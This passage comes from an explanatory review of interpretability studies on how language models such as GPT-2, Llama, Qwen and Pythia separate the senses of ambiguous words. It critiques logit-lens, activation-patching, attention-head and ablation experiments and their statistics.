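| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence | 2.1 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
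| Qwen2.5-32B | cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

For Llama and Qwen, some KL values were too extreme to average meaningfully, so the researchers ranked the values from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

In the late layers of all three models, the predictions kept diverging while the vectors moved partway back together. Scott and colleagues conclude that the models keep the difference between the senses but store it in a form that cosine distance measures poorly. They offer this as the reason Capone and colleagues found so little agreement between vectors and ratings.

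The researchers also write that the predictions differed most where the vectors differed least, but their numbers don't support this. In GPT-2, the distance between the vectors is more than twice as large in the late layers as in the early ones, and in Llama the two distances are equal. The distance does fall from the middle layers to the late ones, but the researchers set the boundaries between these groups after looking at early results, and Qwen's "middle" group covers 34 of its 64 layers. Qwen's distance also rises again in the last layer, to 0.50.

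### How vector length can raise the KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the length of the vectors, which cosine distance ignores. Suppose that in a later layer of the toy model the furry bat is at (9, 6) and the wooden bat at (6, 9). Their directions are now much closer, so the cosine distance falls from 0.40 to 0.08. But the gap between each bat's two scores has grown from 2 to 3, so the KL divergence rises from 1.5 to 2.7. Scott and colleagues found the same pattern, which in this example comes entirely from longer vectors.

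Real models such as GPT-2, Llama and Qwen guard against this by rescaling each vector to a standard size just before they compute the scores. If we shrink the toy model's later vectors to the length of the earlier ones, the KL divergence is 0.36, and it falls as the distance falls.

Scott and colleagues describe multiplying each layer's vector by the model's stored token vectors, and they don't mention the rescaling. They seem to have left it out, because their KL divergences are very high. The constant of 10⁻¹⁰ that they added to avoid dividing by zero limits the KL divergence to about 23, and GPT-2's average in the late layers is 16.5. An average that high would mean that a word the model strongly expects in one context is typically about ten million times less likely in the other. But after a phrase like "The grizzly bear", a model normally spreads its prediction over many words, and the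 researchers' KL threshold for "different" predictions was only 0.5. Vectors in these models tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so part of the steady rise in KL divergence probably comes from their length.

Scott and colleagues also computed the cosine distance between the two lists of scores, which doesn't depend on length. In GPT-2 this distance kept rising to the end (from 0.10 to 0.29 to 0.41 for words like "mouse"), although the distance between the vectors fell. In Llama it fell in the late layers (0.51, 0.65, 0.55), and in Qwen it fell too. The claim that the predictions keep diverging is therefore better supported for GPT-2 than for the two larger models, where it depends on the KL divergence alone. Repeating the analysis with the rescaling step would settle this with little effort.

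### Swapping one vector for another

The logit lens only reads a vector. To find out whether a vector affects the output, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. For the word "arm", Scott and colleagues did the following:

1. Run the model on "She broke her arm playing soccer" and save the vector for "arm" at one layer.
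2. Run the model on "They decided to arm the guards" and stop at the same layer.
3. Replace the vector for "arm" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and record the ten most likely next tokens.
5. Count how many of them are also among the ten most likely tokens for the first sentence.

They did this at every layer and in both directions. The table gives the average share of the ten tokens that matched, for homonyms:

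| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

A patch in the last layer has to succeed, because the model computes its next-token prediction from that vector alone. Using the vector from the first sentence therefore produces the first sentence's prediction, and the same would happen with "the" or "cat", or with any two sentences. A patch one or two layers earlier is nearly as certain to work, because little calculation remains that could change the outcome. The late-layer result therefore doesn't prove Scott and colleagues' claim that the vectors still carry the distinction between senses after moving closer together.

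This argument depends on where the researchers read the prediction, because a decoder predicts a next token at every position, not only at the end of the text. Scott and colleagues write that they inserted the vector at the target word and let the model "generate final predictions", which could mean the prediction right after "arm" or the one at the end of the sentence.

The results suggest that the researchers read the prediction right after "arm". If they had read it after "guards", a patch to "arm" in the last layer would have done nothing, because there is no later layer in which "guards" could attend to "arm". The match would have dropped toward the last layer instead of rising to 95%. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports such a drop in three decoders. The models completed sentences such as "the student will be seen by the", where the answer was the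 subject of the previous sentence. Patching the subject worked in the early layers, but only patching the final token worked in the late layers.

For a second measure, Scott and colleagues divided the patched prediction's KL divergence from the sentence's original prediction by its divergence from the prediction of the sentence that supplied the vector. The ratio was above 600 in the late layers of all three models. These large values also follow from the design, because the denominator goes to 0 and the ratio to infinity as the patched prediction becomes identical to the one it copies.

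The middle layers are more informative because the remaining layers can still use "They decided to" to shift the prediction back toward the verb. Yet about seven or eight of the ten tokens came from the other sentence. So by the middle of the model, the word's vector already holds most of what the context contributes to the next prediction.

The early-layer results are harder to interpret without knowing how many tokens matched before patching. For this reason, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures the effect of a patch against the unpatched run. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 40%, so an early-layer figure of 23 to 34% could mean that the patch had no effect.

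Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) caution in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring a prediction by patching layer 10 doesn't show that layer 10 computed the relevant information, because a vector at that layer contains the results of all the layers before it. A patch also moves everything that differs between the two sentences, so they recommend pairs that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The two "arm" sentences don't meet this standard, because nearly every word differs.

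### Which pairs the researchers kept

The patching experiment included only pairs whose predictions had a KL divergence above 1, so the finding that predictions differ at the end partly reflects how the pairs were selected. Selection matters less for the logit lens, where the threshold was 0.5 and excluded far fewer pairs. Neither filter explains how the difference develops from layer to layer.

The filter seems to have favored pairs that differ in grammar. About 47 of the 66 homonym pairs that Scott and colleagues used to patch GPT-2 use the word as two different parts of speech, like the "arm" pair. A verb and a noun are followed by different words whatever they mean, so such a pair passes easily. The candidate pair "The brown bat hangs upside down" and "The wooden bat hits balls hard" did not pass for any of the three models. After either "bat", a model may well predict "is" or "was".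 The patches therefore transferred a lot of grammar along with the sense, and the experiment can't separate the two.

For a few pairs in the logit lens experiment, the reported results don't fit the described method. Scott and colleagues write that they took the vector "at the target word position". In the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the cue follows the word, so a decoder has the same vector for "pen" in both sentences, and both the cosine distance and the KL divergence at "pen" must be 0. But the paper lists this pair as having passed the test of different predictions for all three models, which is impossible if the test was run at "pen". The same is true of "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing", and, for two of the models, of a pair in which both sentences begin "The crane".

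They most likely checked the predictions at the end of the sentence but took the measurements at the target word. Their description of the check doesn't specify the position, but their released code could confirm it. Three pairs out of about 160 hardly affect an average. The larger concern is that a pair could pass the check because of words that come after the target, which cannot affect the measured vector. "The bank of the river was muddy" is another sentence in which the clarifying word comes after the target.

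### The word-order control

Scott and colleagues ran their control with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", on Llama only. The median cosine distances were:

| Words | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Same word, reordered sentence | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The homonyms' vectors were further apart than those from the reordered sentences at every layer, so position and role alone don't explain the distance. But the reordered sentences use the same vocabulary, while the homonym sentences share almost no words. A fairer control would put an unambiguous word in two unrelated sentences, such as "The cat slept on the sofa" and "We took our cat to the vet". Without it, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the two senses and how much from the different wording.

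The control words show the same rise and partial fall. From the middle to the late layers, the distance shrank by about 15% for the control words and 12% for the homonyms. A word like "cat" has no second sense to separate, so the late convergence probably happens to words in general in Llama.

Scott and colleagues didn't correct their distances for anisotropy. They reply that earlier work found decoder vectors to be most crowded together in the middle layers, which would make the distances there look smaller rather than larger. This is reasonable, but Capone and colleagues found large differences between models, which is a reason to measure the crowding in each one.

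### Zeroing one layer at a time

In their last experiment, Scott and colleagues set the vectors at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts was lost in the layers after it. In GPT-2, zeroing an early layer removed almost all of the cosine distance, and zeroing a late layer removed about 10%. Qwen behaved similarly, and the loss was nearly complete until around layer 30. In Llama, zeroing a layer removed only 4 to 14% of the distance but 95 to 100% of the KL divergence.

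They conclude that the models reach the same result through different layers, but they did not test the differences between models statistically. They found no explanation in the models' designs, since Llama and Qwen share most of their main components and still behaved differently.

It is unclear what the experiment removed. A layer's vectors are a running total of everything the model has computed so far. If the researchers had zeroed that total for every word, the model could not have distinguished the two sentences from then on, and every loss would have been 100%. The losses were smaller, which implies that the researchers zeroed something narrower, perhaps only the target word's vector. Any claim about which layers matter depends on what they zeroed. Zero is also an unusual value for a vector, so the model's predictions may get worse for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Heimersheim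 and Nanda generally recommend replacing a vector with one from another sentence, as in patching.

### What a small distance can mean

When scoring a decoder, researchers should exclude pairs whose cue follows the target word. If the cue comes first and the target word's two vectors are close only in the last layers, the model may still separate the senses well, because those layers also prepare the next word. For example, "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat" can both continue with a full stop, so the two vectors for "bat" may be similar in those layers because they predict the same thing.

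The next word is not a reliable test of understanding, because a model could distinguish the two senses of "bat" and still make the same prediction after both sentences. A better test continues the text to a point where the sense matters, for example by adding "It had large" and comparing the probability of "wings" in the two cases. If the model's vectors for "bat" are close together at every layer and it also fails this test, it has probably not resolved the ambiguity. If it passes, the distances between the vectors did not capture all the information it has about the word's sense.

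Scott and colleagues suggest taking vectors from the middle layers, where the two uses of a word are furthest apart. But they had no human ratings or same-sense pairs, so their peak marks the layers where two contexts differ most, which may not be the layers that best match people's judgments. Pythia-410M matched the RAW-C ratings best at its last layer, and the D-Score of the two largest GPT-2 models also peaked at the last layer.

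No fixed depth therefore allows a fair comparison of all models. Researchers should choose each model's layer separately, using the split by word described earlier, and publish the scores for all layers. To study what a model will write, they can compare its output probabilities instead of distances between vectors.

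## Which attention heads bring the context in

A disambiguation score shows how well a model's vectors reflect the context, but not which parts of the model brought the context in. In a transformer, only attention heads move information from one token to another, so whatever "marinated" adds to the vector for "lamb" must pass through at least one of them. Rivière and Trott used the noun sentences in RAW-C to look for the heads that bring in this context in two Pythia models. Pythia-14M has 24 heads, 4 in each of its 6 layers, and Pythia-410M has 384, 16 in each of its 24 layers.

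### Query and key matrices

As described earlier, a head scores each token by comparing the query for "lamb" with that token's key. Written out with the head's query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, the score for token j is

score(lamb, j) = (W_Q · x_lamb) · (W_K · x_j) / √d

Here x is a token's current vector and d is the number of entries in a query. The head turns these scores into weights with the same exponential formula that turns a model's final scores into next-token probabilities.

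Suppose each word in "They liked the marinated lamb" is one token. In a toy head, the query for "lamb" is (3, 0), the key for an adjective is (1, 0) and the key for any other word is (0, 1). Without the division by √d, "marinated" scores 3 and the other four words score 0. The weight on "marinated" is e³/(e³ + 4), or 0.83, and each of the other words gets 0.04. A word's weight also depends on the scores of the other words. In "They liked the tender marinated lamb", both adjectives score 3 and get 0.45 each.

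The query and key matrices determine where a head reads, and the value matrix determines what it copies from there into the vector for "lamb". *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that people can plot where a head reads and interpret the plot directly, while the copied vectors are dense lists of numbers with no obvious interpretation. Rivière and Trott studied only where heads read.

In ordinary text, it is rarely clear which earlier word a head should attend to. It is clear in test sentences with ambiguous nouns, because the writer includes exactly one word that settles the noun's sense. For each head, a researcher can average the attention weight from the noun to that cue, such as from "lamb" to "marinated", over all the sentences. When the tokenizer split a cue into pieces, Rivière and Trott averaged the weights on the pieces. Adding them might have been better, since a head that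 gives 0.4 to each half of a word gives 0.8 to the whole word.

### Two sharp rises early in training

The developers of Pythia saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout its 143,000 training steps. Rivière and Trott computed R² at 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M and at 20 checkpoints of the larger models. R² rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 2.1 billion and 4.2 billion tokens. Pythia-14M was close to its final score by step 2,000, but the larger models kept improving long after that.

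They then looked for heads whose attention to the cue rose at the same time as R². For each head, they fitted a line predicting R² at each checkpoint from the head's average attention to the cue at that checkpoint. In Pythia-14M, the strongest results came from heads 1 and 2 of layer 3, written (3,1) and (3,2). Head (3,2), mentioned earlier, gave the cue an average weight of 0.76 by the end of training, 3.7 standard deviations above the average for the model's heads. In Pythia-410M, most of the heads that attended strongly to the cue were in layers 1 to 4, with a few more in layers 22 to 24.

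The attention of some heads explained as much as 77% of the variance in R² over training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anything that grows during training will track R² to some extent. In Pythia-14M, the logarithm of the step number alone explained about 85% of the variance.

Other abilities also appeared at these steps. Rivière and Trott compared the probabilities that Pythia-14M gave to phrases in normal order ("wooden beam") and in reverse ("beam wooden"). The model's preference for the normal order jumped at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and this preference predicted R² much better than the step number did. So the model was also learning how English combines nouns with their modifiers when its vectors began to separate the senses of "lamb", and the separation may be a by-product of that learning.

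### The cue or just the previous word?

In RAW-C, the cue always comes right before the noun, so these heads may be 1-back heads, which attend to the previous word whatever it is. Rivière and Trott ran three tests to check for this.

The first test subtracted each head's average attention to the previous word from its attention to the cue. Both candidate heads in Pythia-14M attended to cues more than to other previous words for part of training, but only (3,2) still did at the end. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed. The average includes words like "the" and "a", so a head that links any noun to its adjective could pass this test even if it had nothing to do with ambiguity.

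The second test used the 310 sentences with filler words before the noun, such as "friendly sort of lamb". In Pythia-14M, head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", but head (3,2) attended mainly to "of". In Pythia-410M, several heads still attended to the cue, some in layer 1 and others as late as layer 24.

The third test used 360 sentences in which the cue was a verb ("He polished the case", "He filed the case") or a noun, as in the earlier example "The glass was broken". In Pythia-14M, the heads that attended to verb cues were almost entirely different from those that attended to noun cues, and most were in layer 6. Neither group overlapped much with the original candidates. In Pythia-410M, a few heads attended to both verb and noun cues, although most of them favored one kind.

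The heads in the small model are thus narrow, while some in the larger model are fairly general. Rivière and Trott suggest that extra parameters leave room for more abstract functions, but call this speculative. They tested only two model sizes, which differ in depth and width as well as in the number of heads.

To pick the most general heads in Pythia-410M, they combined five measurements into a disambiguation index. Each is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a head exceeds the average head:

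index = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅) / 5

Each head's score is the average of five z-scores, which measure how closely its attention tracks R² over training, its result in the 1-back comparison, and its attention to the cue when the cue is a noun, a verb or a modifier separated by filler words. Most heads had low scores, and a handful scored above 2. A high average doesn't guarantee that a head does well on all five measurements, because one z-score of 10 and four of 0 also average 2. Head (1,7) attended to the cue in both sets of altered sentences but was not among the top six heads, which Rivière and Trott chose for their next experiment.

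### Disabling heads

High attention doesn't show that a head matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers changed a model's attention patterns drastically without changing its predictions. It also describes a study in which heads that attended strongly to neighboring words were among the least important when removed. Kadem and Zheng conclude that claims about what a head does need to be tested by intervening on it.

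Rivière and Trott intervened on the query and key matrices by either setting both to zero or restoring their values from the first training step, when the head had learned almost nothing.

Setting the query and key matrices to zero makes all the scores equal, so the toy head gives each of the five words a weight of 0.2. The weight on "marinated" falls from 0.83 to 0.20, but the head still copies some information from this cue. The usual form of zero ablation, as Kadem and Zheng describe it, sets the head's output to zero instead. Rivière and Trott's version tests whether it matters where the head attends, and may understate how much the head as a whole contributes.

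Any change to a layer might lower R², so they also disabled control heads. In Pythia-14M, these were the other two heads of layer 3. In Pythia-410M, they matched each of the six chosen heads with a head from the same layer that had a lower index. The table shows how much more R² fell when they disabled the chosen heads instead of the controls:

| Model and layers | Matrices set to zero | Early values restored |
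|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M, best layer (3) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-410M, average of all layers | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-410M, best layer (24) | no difference | no difference |

The effect in Pythia-14M is large relative to the intact model's R², which is only 0.15 at the end of training. Zeroing the chosen heads reduced R² by 21% of its intact value beyond the reduction from disabling the controls. When the early values were restored instead, the extra reduction was 33%.

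The effect in Pythia-410M was about 30 times smaller. It was mostly confined to the first twelve layers and had disappeared by the last ones. Averaged over all layers, it was statistically significant, but the regressions treat neighboring checkpoints as separate observations even though they are versions of the same model, so differences of 0.001 deserve little weight.

The experiment also showed that the job of bringing in context can shift between heads during training. In Pythia-14M, disabling head (3,1) hurt performance most early in training, and disabling (3,2) hurt it most later. At step 2,000, disabling both heads hurt performance far more than disabling either one, but by the end of training, disabling (3,2) alone hurt it nearly as much as disabling both. Rivière and Trott call this shift "passing the baton".

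The most important head in Pythia-14M at the end of training is (3,2), which attends to "of" in "friendly sort of lamb". Part of the model's R² therefore depends on the cue being the previous word, and the model would probably do worse on sentences that separate the cue from the ambiguous word.

### Why the larger model hardly suffers

Rivière and Trott think that heads in Pythia-410M may overlap in function, so that when one is removed, others make up for it. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

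Intervening on some heads can also change what other heads do. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" with the right name. To stop the model from finding "Sally", they had to intervene on 3 to 10% of its heads. When they also held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a head in a later layer starts to. Holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed in Pythia-410M would show whether later heads hide the effect of an intervention there in the same way.

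Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar trend with model size for neurons. They replaced the activity of sense-selective neurons with its average and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The change was 3 to 5 times as large as for a matched group of other neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large in models with 12 to 13 billion. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined phrases whose translation depends on the context, covering 50 phenomena in four models. Some heads helped with several of these phenomena and language pairs, and the translation models also appeared to develop redundant heads during training.

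Another possibility is that Rivière and Trott disabled the wrong heads. They chose heads that attend to the cue in many kinds of sentence, but measured R² only on the original sentences, where the cue is always the previous word and a simple 1-back head is enough. They acknowledge that the most general heads may not matter most for this type of sentence. The near-zero result is consistent with each of these explanations.

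The choice of control heads adds uncertainty. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared nine random sets of control heads in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters and found that the effect of disabling them depended heavily on the set. It recommends using at least five sets when disabling the controls has a large or unexpected effect. Rivière and Trott used one control for each chosen head. They could draw more in Pythia-410M, which has 16 heads per layer, but not in Pythia-14M, where the two chosen heads and their two controls make up all of layer 3.

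### The same model trained nine more times

The random seed determines the parameters a neural network starts training with. The Pythia team released nine further training runs of Pythia-14M with different seeds. Rivière and Trott repeated the first phase of their study on all nine.

The learning curves were very similar across runs. In every run, R² rose sharply at about the same checkpoints, and attention to the cue changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Two researchers who each studied a different run could therefore find that Pythia-14M uses context about equally well but in different layers.

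Rivière and Trott did not repeat the stress tests or the ablations on these runs, so it is unknown whether the key head is a 1-back head in all of them or whether disabling it always does as much damage.

### What one model can tell us about others

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* asks what a finding about one model allows researchers to conclude about models they haven't examined. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so "head (3,2) brings in the cue" can't be a general claim about language models. Trott proposes five respects in which a finding might carry over:

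- function: the other model also has heads that do this
- position: they are at a similar depth
- development: they appear at a similar point in training
- relation: they connect to other parts of the model in the same way
- configuration: their weights have a similar geometry

A finding can hold in one of these respects and fail in another. Trott tested development and position with 1-back heads, using the nine extra runs of four Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The text consisted of ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence with n tokens, the measure for a head is

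1-back attention = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the weight from token i to token j.

Strong 1-back attention emerged at around step 1,000 in all four model sizes. A single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's attention across all runs. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The position of the strongest heads varied much more. In Pythia-14M, they were in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run.

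Rivière and Trott found the same split for attention to the cue. The cue in RAW-C is always the previous word, so the two studies probably describe many of the same heads. Their agreement on timing is weaker support than two independent results would be. Trott also cites work by others in which several kinds of specialized heads began to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens.

The 1-back study measured where heads attend but did not disable any of them, so it shows that similar attention patterns appear at similar times, not that the heads do the same job. It is also an easy case, as Trott says, because the runs share an architecture and training text. The timing found in Pythia may not hold for Llama or Qwen, and researchers often can't check because most developers don't release repeated runs or checkpoints.

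Trott argues that generalizing across models will still be necessary even if automated tools soon find the relevant heads in any new model, because researchers will need a way to describe how the resulting maps resemble or differ from one another.

### Equal scores, different heads

No 2026 study seems to have repeated the RAW-C experiment on more models, but two have examined how much attention heads vary between training runs.

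He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied ten training runs of Pythia-160M, which has 144 heads. One of the tasks was to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. The researchers replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from a run on another sentence, a form of the activation patching described earlier. They looked for the smallest set of heads that would switch the model to the other sentence's answer on more than 90% of prompts. The number of heads they needed was:

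| Heads needed | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

In one run, a single head could switch the answer on 99.4% of prompts. In another, the best single head managed 23.6%.

The heads also changed within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set of heads sufficient for the answer ranged from one to five. This resembles the baton-passing in Pythia-14M, though the task was different and the test more direct.

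Bali, Stanley and colleagues (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026) compared attention heads across training runs without choosing a task. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, most of them 50 times. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern. In a typical 8-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match, and the mismatch grew with longer texts.

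Bali and colleagues also found that the running total each layer adds to was more stable across runs than the heads were. This total is the kind of vector a disambiguation score uses. They measured the two with different statistics, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret, but the greater stability fits the results for Pythia-14M, whose nine runs learned to separate senses on a similar schedule with the key head in different places.

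An equal R² is therefore no evidence that two models work the same way internally. One could rely on a single head and the other on several, or one on a narrow head and the other on a general one. Their scores could then diverge on different sentences, such as those with filler words between the cue and the noun. Rankings based on a single run of each model also leave out the variation between runs. Rivière and Trott's nine runs ended with different R² values, so a small gap between two models may reflect their random seeds more than their size or design.

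### Sentences without ratings

Human ratings exist only for the original RAW-C sentences. Rivière and Trott could therefore measure where heads attend in altered sentences, such as those with "friendly sort of lamb", but not whether the model's vectors for "lamb" in them match people's judgments. They have only attention data to support the finding that some heads in Pythia-410M are general, and they measured the heads' effect on R² with only one sentence pattern. They suggest collecting ratings for the altered sentences. A researcher could then disable head (1,14), for example, and test whether R² falls more when filler words keep 1-back heads from contributing.

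The study also lacks the unambiguous control discussed earlier, such as "marinated pork", although measuring attention on such phrases would need no new ratings.
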